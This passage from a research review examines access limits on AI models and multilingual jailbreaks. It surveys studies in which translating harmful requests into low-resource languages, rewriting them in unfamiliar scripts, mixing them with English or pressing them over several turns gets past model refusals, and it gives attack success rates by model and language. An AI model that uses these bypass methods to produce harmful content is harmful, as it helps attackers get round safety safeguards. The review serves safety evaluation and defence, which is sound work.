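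Hall and colleagues are more favourable to openness, even where misuse is possible. They point out that security specialists have overwhelmingly defended work on tools such as encrypted messaging, even though criminals use them, because the same functions also protect journalists and dissidents. They accept that the right answer depends on context.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare a limit with. Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk takes account of what attackers can get elsewhere. Researchers often justify publication similarly, by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That makes sense for setting a common policy, but it is a poor way to estimate what a limit achieves when competitors haven't adopted it.

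### Testing each limit against the principle

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests testing an access limit by assuming that the attacker knows exactly how it works and asking what still stops him. If only a secret stops him, it also matters how many people share the secret and whether the developer can replace it for one person without disturbing the rest. By this test, the objection is decisive against a hidden address with no other protection, but weak against individual credentials. Limits by language and country contain no secret, so they are weak for a different reason.

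**Language.** English is not a secret, and anyone can use a translation program. If a chatbot accepts only English, a scammer who speaks only Zulu can translate his request and the answer. Keeping the permitted language secret would gain the developer almost nothing. In Shannon's terms, the choice of one language out of 100 is a key with 100 possible values, and an attacker could try them all in an afternoon.

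A language limit doesn't keep such people out, but a filter might still block translation attacks. This protection doesn't rely on obscurity, because knowing about the filter doesn't help an attacker get round it. Its strength depends on how reliably a language allow-list recognises what it should reject. But hiding which languages are weak would be exactly what Bellovin and Bush warned against.

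A regional block is a weak identity check, so "security through obscurity" is the wrong name for its problem. It requires users to show that they are outside the blocked region. The rule is usually public, and an attacker who knows it also knows what to fake. People can borrow or buy network addresses, phone numbers and payment cards, and resellers can supply ready-made access. The block's value depends on how much trouble and money it takes to fool.

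Some of the evidence does work a little like a key. A developer can ban one phone number or payment card without affecting anyone else, and the banned user then has to get another. A network address works less well because many people may share one, and people can change theirs easily. The country itself can't work as a key because the developer can't assign a user a new one.

A developer that relies on a hidden address does depend on a secret, and it is the kind Kerckhoffs distrusted. Every legitimate user knows the address, and any of them can pass it on by accident. The developer can't make one person forget it, so it has to move the system and tell every legitimate user the new address, which any of them could then leak again.

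Attackers may not need a leak. If the address follows a naming pattern with 10,000 plausible possibilities, a program that tries ten a second will find it in under 17 minutes. Outsiders did guess the address of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A long random address would be practically impossible to guess, so it would pass one of the Princeton post's tests for a good secret, but it would fail the other because everyone uses the same address. A developer that wants to keep a test system private can easily add a login, and hiding the address as well does no harm.

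A password or digital certificate that belongs to one user is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. An attacker who knows everything about the login system still can't get in without one. If someone steals a credential, the developer can cancel it and issue another without affecting other users. Releases restricted this way don't rely on obscurity, even if the developer also keeps the list of users private.

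Kerckhoffs's warning about long campaigns still applies. A developer can easily replace a stolen credential only after noticing the theft, and a thief who behaves like the real user may go unnoticed for months. Cancelling the credential also doesn't take back the answers the thief has already received, so it helps less when a single answer could do serious harm than when a criminal needs access for many weeks.

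A restricted release has another secret, the model's trained parameters. Anyone who copies them can run the model without a credential, and the developer can't change them as it would a password. However, the developer can keep them from users by running the model on its own computers, no matter how many people use it.

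## How much less safe are models outside English?

The case for language filters assumes that refusals are weaker outside English. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4's refusals were weaker in low-resource languages. Later results vary widely, and some models are less safe in English than in Bengali.

### The first measurements

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate requests and sent them to GPT-4. They tested 12 languages, according to Slator's *Large Language Model Translation Safety*. Fewer than 1% of the requests got past the model's refusals in English, compared with 79% in low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues put the rate for high-resource languages below 15%. Translation was cheap, at two cents per 1,000 characters, and Google's service already covered 77 low-resource languages.

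Yong and colleagues reached 79% by counting a request as a success if it worked in at least one of the low-resource languages they tried. If 32% of requests succeeded in each of four languages, independently, then about 79% (1 − 0.68⁴) would succeed in at least one. A persistent attacker can switch languages in the same way, so the figure fairly measures what such a person could do, but it overstates the weakness of any one language.

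In the same month, Deng and colleagues introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, which other researchers still use. They first sent the requests unaltered. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

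Deng and colleagues then added a malicious instruction to each request, as a second jailbreak on top of translation. GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers in English rose from 0.95% to 28.25%, and the rate in other languages was about 12 percentage points higher than that. The rate differed little between languages with more training text and those with less. The researchers suspected that the malicious instruction had such a large effect that it hid the differences between languages. When they let the attacker switch between languages, GPT-4's rate reached 79.05%. This almost matches the figure from Yong and colleagues, who used translation alone, but the match is a coincidence.

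A harmful answer may not be useful to the person who asked for it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Language Barrier* that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers to malicious requests in low-resource languages, but that its answers were also less relevant because it followed instructions less well. Yong and colleagues thought GPT-4 was still capable enough in these languages to produce harmful content.

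### Plain requests to newer models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. One of its test sets was AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests that Yong and colleagues also drew on. For five of the languages, the table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew an unsafe answer with no jailbreak beyond translation.

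| Model | English | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6 | 7.9 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.7 | 12.7 | 18.7 | 21.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 27.9 | 51.9 | 34.8 | 34.0 |

The safety gap between English and the other languages tested had almost disappeared in the two closed models but was still very large in the four open-weight ones. On HarmBench, a harder set of 200 requests, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 8% in Bengali and 4% in English, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them to 1.5% in Bengali and 6% in English. The small gap in closed models weakens the case for language limits, because a developer can enforce them only on those models. The closed models may still have had weaknesses in languages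 with less text than the ones tested.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests more often, on average, in languages that are not on Meta's list of supported languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, sent the model 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. It complied with an average of 3.8% of requests in the six languages on Meta's list and 21.4% in the other eight.

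Meta's list of supported languages was a reasonable but rough guide to where the model was weak. The model complied with 10% of requests in Thai, which Meta supported, but only 3% in Dutch, which it didn't. The model was also weak in some languages that aren't low-resource. It complied with 25% of requests in Japanese and 29% in Korean, though Yoruba was far worse at 83%.

Some recent open models have largely closed the gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates for eight leading open models on translated requests. In nine languages running alphabetically from Albanian to Bulgarian, including Amharic, Basque and Bengali, Qwen-27B's rate was at most 0.6%, while Olmo-32B's was at least 7.8% and reached 25.8% in Albanian. For these two models, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of language. Qwen-27B's low rates also show that developers can avoid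 weak refusals in Amharic or Basque.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) concluded that translating a single message no longer works well as a jailbreak against commercial models. They tested English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model was safest in English, but the differences in harmful answers between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

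Their sample had only 47 requests, because they wanted ones that Google Translate had rendered very well. They translated each request back into English, compared it with the original on three measures, and kept it only if it scored at least one standard deviation above average on all three. With so few requests, a single answer changed a rate by about two percentage points. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also no longer new.

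Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues recorded for an older ChatGPT model in Kiswahili. That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the older figure seems to come from tests in which Deng and colleagues added a malicious instruction. ChatGPT averaged about 81% outside English in those tests. Marx and Dunaiski didn't add the instruction in this test.

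### Jailbreaks and long conversations

Attackers can combine translation with another jailbreak. Atil and colleagues tested this with two known methods, one that rewrites the request as a formula in formal logic and one that adds rules and odd strings of text to make a refusal less likely. English was the safest language overall on plain requests but the least safe with the logic method. Telugu, which was among the least safe on plain requests, became the safest with that method. The researchers suggest that models interpret such tricks better in languages they are more proficient in. Lemofouet and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable, but its results show this mainly for plain requests.

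Some results differ sharply from the averages. When the jailbreak added rules and odd text, Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers to the HarmBench requests in English, but it did to 45% in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers was 15% in English, 5% in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. A model that looks equally safe in every language when people ask plainly may therefore be much less safe in some languages when they use a jailbreak, including major languages such as Chinese.

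Marx and Dunaiski also tested conversations in which the user works towards a harmful goal over several messages. They took 55 conversations from a collection that had already worked as jailbreaks, translated them automatically and sent them to seven models. Across the models, the share that led to harmful answers ranged from 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 83.6% (GPT-4o-mini) in English, from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans, and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. Rates were lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

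An attacker who can hold such a conversation has little reason to translate it, so a language filter would hardly slow him down. The test somewhat favours English, because human testers wrote and refined the conversations in English before anyone translated them.

The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the translations and carry on the conversations themselves. The average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, which Marx and Dunaiski take as evidence that bad translation had made the attacks less successful. But success in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points, more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa, so translation can't explain the whole gain. Much of it probably came from having a person who could adapt to the model's replies. The samples were again small, with 9 to 26 conversations per model in each language.

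*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, over long exchanges in seven languages. Jailbreaks were not consistently easier in other languages than in English. Gemini 3 Flash was more susceptible in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was less susceptible in Hindi and Telugu.

Some evidence points the other way. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models a tool and recorded whether they used it when someone made a harmful request. They used it 31.7% of the time in English, 66.7% in Swahili and 79.4% in Lao. The test included only 18 harmful requests. The smaller models used the tool for nearly everything, whether or not they understood the request, so the figures partly reflect confusion.

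### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran a much larger test with MultiJail. They took 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly small and fast ones, and varied the settings that control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent each configuration all 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages and collected 1.9 million answers.

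Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models mostly did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Models that the team tested at several settings have extra weight in this count, but the proportion is similar (six of 16) when each model counts once.

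A simple success rate can't show whether a model is weak in Swahili or whether the Swahili version of the test happens to contain some unusually hard requests. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues adapted a method that examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different tests. It treats each model as a pupil and each request as a question, and a safe answer counts as correct. The chance of a safe answer is

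*P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])*

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first bracket describes the model. θ is its general level of safety, and δ is how much better or worse it does in a particular language. The second bracket describes the difficulty of the question, which is the sum of how hard the request is in English (β), how much harder the language makes every request (γ), and how much harder it makes this one (τ). Finally, α measures how well the request distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

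For example, suppose α is 1, the model's safety is 2 and the request's difficulty in English is 0. The chance of a safe answer is then 88%. If translation into Swahili adds 1 to the difficulty, the chance falls to 73%.

The statistical model confirmed that Grok's low safety in English was not due to a few unusual requests. It also showed that some requests were much harder to handle safely in certain languages than in others. These cases were most common in Javanese and Swahili, and often concerned physical crimes such as theft. Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in this extra difficulty, but it caused some extreme cases. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car was translated as one about warming it.

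Grok's apparent safety in Bengali doesn't seem to come from failing to understand the questions. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed incomprehension, and it found them in 2.2% of cases. Correcting for them changed the success rates by less than one point. The pattern reappeared in a second test set, XSafety, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. The team doesn't know the cause, but it may lie in how each company trains its models, since models from the same family tend to share the pattern.

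Even where average safety is equal, an attacker who repeats requests may succeed more often in a low-resource language. Zhang and colleagues found that answers in these languages varied more from one try to the next. Suppose that in English 10% of harmful requests always work and the rest never do. Trying each request ten times would still succeed for only 10% of them. If every request in Swahili works 10% of the time, the average is the same, but ten independent tries would succeed at least once for about 65% of requests.

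### Why the results seem to conflict

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When a model had answered a request safely in English, it answered the translated request unsafely 21.9% to 44.4% of the time on average, depending on the model. These rates are far higher than those reported by Marx and Dunaiski or Zhang and colleagues, who published five months earlier.

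Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data and so benefits when developers worry about this problem. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same study. It used a commercial translation service and an automatic grader to produce and score more than 210,000 answers, about 266 per model in each language. The company published this account in December 2025, so the models must date from that year or earlier.

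Part of the disagreement comes from what the rates measure. Migone counted only requests that a model had handled safely in English, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared the rates for all requests, so both can be right about the same model. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 12 in Swahili, and that 8 of those 12 are among the 80 it handled safely in English. The model is safer in Swahili by Zhang and colleagues' measure, at 12% against 20%. Translation still gets past its refusals for 8 of 80 requests, or 10%, by Migone's measure.

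Migone's measure is better for judging a language filter because it counts what an attacker gains by translating. In the example, the attacker gets help with 28 requests using both languages and 20 using only English. But the measure can't show that a language is less safe than English, because even a model that was equally unreliable in every language would fail on some different requests in each.

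The results also depend heavily on which languages are tested. Zhang and colleagues included only a few low-resource languages, all with many millions of speakers, while Migone tested 78. According to Welo Data, the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Africa's Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 30% of answers were unsafe in the Indo-European languages, 41% to 45% would be unsafe in the African families. A single language can noticeably change an average. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B complied with an average of 14.8% of requests outside English, but excluding Yoruba lowers that average to 9.1%.

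The loss of safety outside English varies as much between models as between languages. Welo Data reports that the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points outside English for some models and by less than 6 for others, which were already unsafe in English. It is hard to say which developer does best. Migone ranked ten models, and nine changed places when he used a different method to select the requests that counted as safe in English, even though the answers were the same.

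Garbled text makes all these figures less certain. Migone found that translation tended to break down in the same languages where safety seemed weakest, so poor translation may explain some of the apparent danger. He still found differences between models after controlling for this. A model can also look safer than it is because it doesn't understand the prompt. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports low attack success rates in several low-resource languages for models that take images as well as text. The models rarely refused in those languages, so the attacks apparently failed because the models didn't understand them. This protection will disappear as models get better at the languages.

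Researchers disagree about how to score nonsensical answers. *Minionese* (2026) counts an attack as successful whenever an automatic judge does not classify the answer as a refusal, so a confused reply can count as a success. Marx and Dunaiski put nonsensical answers in a separate category. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, gives harmful help with 10 and responds to 30 with nonsense, its attack success rate is 40% under the first rule and 10% under the second.

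Most of these studies also use another AI model to judge the answers, and the results depend on which model is used. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2, whose safety judgments matched those of human reviewers at least 93% of the time. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead, GPT-4o-mini's measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A difference of that size could reverse a small gap between languages, but not a 50-point gap like those in Llama 3.1 8B.

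At least one contradiction remains unexplained. Marx and Dunaiski found DeepSeek safest in English and weaker in Kiswahili, while Zhang and colleagues found it least safe in English, although both used requests from MultiJail. They used different translations and judges, and possibly different model versions. With a sample of 47, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Requests about weapons and attacks

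Most of these test sets mix serious crimes with insults, misinformation and bad medical advice. Developers who limit access are often more worried about terrorism, weapons and cyberattacks, but far fewer researchers have compared how safely models handle requests about these in different languages.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety of models in English and Korean. Experts wrote 1,235 requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, political violence, organised crime and sensitive military information, and native speakers translated them. Where a request mentioned an American place or institution, the translators also made versions with a Korean equivalent, to separate the effect of the language from that of the setting. Each request had up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain, weighted from 1 to 3 by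 severity. If three questions have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer containing only the most serious item scores 3/6, or 50 out of 100. A refusal scores zero.

The average score across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. It was lower for 12 of the 14 models and in all four subject areas. Replacing American details with Korean ones lowered it by about 4 more points. The team had expected the opposite, that unfamiliar Korean details would get past safety training built around Western examples.

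Part of this difference came from the jailbreaks in the requests. Testers had refined them through repeated attempts on American models, and translation seems to have spoiled some of the wording that made them work. So Lee and colleagues removed the jailbreaks and asked for the same things in one or two plain sentences. The five closed models from American companies were still safer in Korean, where their compliance rate was 4.5 percentage points lower than in English. For the five open models from outside Korea, the rate was 6.0 points higher in Korean.

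For these requests, blocking Korean would on average have given the closed models no extra protection. Korean is a medium-resource language, so this result is weak evidence about Zulu or Lao. Some of the apparent safety also came from a general reluctance to answer, as some models refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English.

Almost nobody has published comparable tests for languages other than English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Public tests for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are mostly in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300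 academic publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received very little attention.

AI developers acknowledged the problem in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they recognised the need to strengthen models' abilities in more languages and to develop tests for neglected ones. Recognising a need commits them to little, and the work is difficult. Someone who writes a test about nerve agents in Telugu, for example, has to know both chemistry and Telugu. Export controls may restrict who can see the questions, and any outside translator or translation service could leak them.

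Automatic judges are a poor substitute for human experts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with other governments, using more than 6,000 requests translated into ten languages. The judges' verdicts differed substantially from the experts' in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest of those tested, especially outside English.

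For the most serious risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring marginal risk, so a test in Telugu would need to establish what a person could already find by searching the web in Telugu. The Forum also advises testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model's training, the guardrail filters around it, or both.

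## Why safety training carries over only in part

A model picks up Swahili from web text in the first stage of training but learns to refuse later, mostly from English examples. Its refusals in Swahili therefore depend mainly on cross-lingual transfer, in which what a model learns in one language carries over to others. To find out why this transfer is incomplete, researchers have studied the internals of small open-weight models. They broadly agree that the refusal mechanism can work in many languages, but that harmful requests in some of them fail to trigger it. They disagree about whether the model recognises those requests as harmful.

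### Shared meanings and the refusal direction

A language model splits a request into short pieces of text and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adjusts the numbers in light of the rest of the request. The numbers at a given layer are the model's internal state at that layer. In the first layers, the state depends heavily on the words, so an English question and its Swahili translation produce quite different states. In the middle layers, the two states become more alike because they increasingly reflect the question's meaning. The last layers turn the result back into words of a particular language.

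*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al.) cites several studies that found such shared states, and others in which models seemed to use English as an intermediate step while working in another language. Because of this sharing, a model that has read about a poison only in English may be able to answer a question about it in Swahili.

A refusal direction is a pattern in the internal state that precedes a refusal. To find it, researchers give a model many harmful and many harmless requests, average the internal states for each group at one layer, and subtract:

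*r = (average state for harmful requests) − (average state for harmless requests)*

They can then score any request by how strongly its internal state shows the pattern. If *h* is the request's state and *v* is the pattern scaled to length one, the score is

*s = h · v*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. As a simplification, the model refuses when the score passes some threshold.

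Two languages share a refusal direction if the pattern that governs refusals in one also governs them in the other. Wang and colleagues tested this by strengthening the English pattern while Google's Gemma 2 9B responded to harmful requests in 14 languages. In most of the languages, the model then complied with none of the requests. Patterns from German and Thai worked about as well. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

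Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. Strengthening the English pattern cut compliance from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The patterns extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, though the evidence comes from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked.

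The English pattern at least halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. So the model can refuse in these languages, but it seldom refuses ordinary harmful requests.

### Does the model recognise the harm?

When a model answers a harmful request in Tajik, it might have failed to detect the harm, or it might have detected it and answered anyway. The output alone doesn't show which happened. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that the second failure is more common. The study tested three models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests per language. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused in ten of the languages, the last six of them low-resource.

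| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 89.7 | 57.0 |
| Arabic | 82.5 | 93.5 | 79.7 |
| Hindi | 66.3 | 92.7 | 67.0 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 74.3 | 44.8 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 67.0 | 40.9 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 66.6 | 20.8 |

The true refusal rates may be somewhat lower, because the automatic judge was more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than a refusal for an answer. Some refusals also had little to do with harm. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones.

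Aziz and colleagues then looked for signs of recognition inside the models. They built a harm pattern from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. This held even in some languages where the model refused few harmful requests. However, harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages.

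As an invented example, suppose a model scores each request for harmfulness and refuses anything above 5. In English, harmful requests score between 7 and 9, and harmless ones between 0 and 2. In Amharic, every score is four points lower, so harmful requests score between 3 and 5, and harmless ones between −4 and −2. The scores still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but none is above 5, so the model answers them all.

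If low scores are the problem, raising them should increase refusals. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the model's internal state, and adjusted the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the classifier flagged a request as harmful, the system strengthened the harm pattern. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 13%.

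The remaining failures had different causes in different models. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered. It had correctly flagged 68% of those that Qwen still answered, but strengthening the pattern did not make Qwen refuse them.

Wang and colleagues had put more weight on whether models recognize harmful requests. They found that the models' internal representations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages than in English. On a measure where 1 is perfect separation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though it complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba, so the measure is a poor guide to which languages are unsafe.

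Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, doubt that models have a common pattern for harm at all. They translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers on the team corrected the translations and wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English refusal direction appeared in each language:

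*share retained = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)*

The share of safety training that carries over is 100% if harmful requests in another language differ from harmless ones along the English pattern as much as they do in English. It is zero if the difference is unrelated to that pattern, and negative if harmful requests score lower on it than harmless ones.

The share was below 10% in every case but one. For literal translations, it was 8.6% for Twi in Qwen2.5, 1.0% for Hausa in the same model and −7.4% for Amharic in Llama. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Cultural adaptation made little difference to these shares, so unfamiliar references can't be the main reason for the weak connection.

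Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models would begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time. This probably understates how often they refuse, since Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili. The estimate misses refusals that are worded differently, and the two teams used different requests.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Oppong and colleagues also think models often understand a request without connecting it to refusal, and they describe a case where Mistral, a French model, complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili. The two papers' main measurements are also compatible, because one team measured how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests and the other measured how far apart the scores are. Suppose harmful requests score 10 points higher than harmless ones in English but only half a point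 higher in Twi. The difference in Twi is then 5% of the difference in English. But if scores within each group typically vary by 0.2 points, a harmful request in Twi will still score higher than a harmless one about 96% of the time.

This doesn't explain the negative shares, such as Amharic in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues found that the scores were in the right direction. The choice of layer may matter. Oppong and colleagues report results for layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 for Llama. Ivanova found that the layers where a language's pattern most resembled the English one were later than usual for Bashkir and earlier than usual for Tajik, so measuring only one layer can miss a connection.

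Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they changed the internal state and saw refusals increase, whereas Oppong and colleagues only measured correlations. But "recognise" may overstate what they found, because a classifier can pick up information in a model's internal state that the model never uses. A safer conclusion is that the internal state often contains information about harm in low-resource languages, but the model makes too little use of it.

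### Scripts and mixed languages

The *Minionese* benchmark suggests that both explanations are right, but for different languages. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, each paired with a similarly worded harmless request. It grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available.

A simple classifier could use the models' internal states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in languages from the top three tiers, including Swahili, where the models usually complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, it did little better than chance on the later layers. According to *Minionese*, models mostly fail to act on the harm they detect in languages like Swahili, while in the lowest tier they cannot reliably detect it. Aziz and colleagues found clearer signs in Yoruba that models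 detect harm, but they looked at middle layers.

Refusals fell sharply between tiers. The team tested each language in four forms: translated plainly, translated back and forth, written in a different script, and mixed with English. For Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese, Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and form. For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, one tier down, it mostly refused in only 31%.

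A model can be fairly safe in a language but very unsafe when that language is written in an unfamiliar script. Llama complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in Chinese, Korean and Hindi written in Latin letters, compared with 15% for Hindi in its normal script. Writing French partly in Cyrillic letters had the opposite effect, with compliance close to zero, although French is also a high-resource language.

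Ivanova's results hint at the same thing. Tajik and Persian speakers can largely understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic letters. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, while Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of them in Persian. There is also much less text available in Tajik than in Persian, so the script may be only part of the reason.

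Mixing languages weakened refusals at every resource level, but unevenly. Among the lowest-resource languages, Llama complied with 85% of requests that mixed English with Zulu and 46% of those that mixed English with Guaraní. The team suspects that mixing interferes with how the model identifies the language, and that an unusual script hides the harm before the model can react to it. These explanations are tentative because the internal measurements in the paper's figures come from plain translations rather than mixed-language requests.

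The high rates for unusual scripts may also be overstated, because a confused reply could count as a success unless it was garbled, very short or in the wrong language. If Llama fails to detect the harm in a Korean request written in Latin letters, it may also fail to interpret the request correctly.

### Safety training in more languages

In 2024, adding languages to safety training looked unpromising. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 before any safety training. It gave harmful answers at similar rates in five high-resource languages (77.4%) and five low-resource ones (80.4%). They then trained it on translated examples of safe answers, balanced across languages. The harmful rate fell to 57.4% in the high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. In Meta's chat version of the model, the rates were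 35.6% and 57.0%.

The gap between languages therefore hardly existed before safety training, which created it by working better in some languages than in others. Shen and colleagues also tried a method that uses a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to score answers. Their reward model picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance, so a model could learn little from it in those languages.

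Since balanced data hadn't closed the gap, Shen and colleagues blamed the shortage of low-resource text in the first stage of training. To check, they applied the same safety training to a version of Llama 2 that had received extra multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 percentage points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra text helped a little but didn't narrow the gap, so this test only weakly supports their explanation.

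Recent attempts have gone much better. *How I Aligned Your Model* expanded 2,500 harmful English requests into more than a million harmful and harmless ones in 44 languages. It trained several small models first to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, then to prefer the better of their own answers. The table shows the results, in percentages, for models that had already received ordinary safety training. The first two measures are averages over up to 60 languages.

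| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |

Languages absent from the training data improved almost as much as the others, so a developer may not need examples in every language. However, languages as poorly represented as Bashkir could still lag behind.

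All four models were worse at maths after the training, which the researchers think may be due to the general-purpose examples they mixed in. Olmo also refused many more harmless requests, though human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable. A developer with more resources might avoid much of this. Qwen3.5 27B, which the team tested but did not train, had very low attack success rates yet refused only 3.5% of harmless requests in the test used for the models in the table.

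Other teams have reported similar gains with fewer languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a method that applies safety training to the parts of a model that several languages share. After training on high-resource languages alone, Gemma 2 9B had an attack success rate of 1.16% on a multilingual test.

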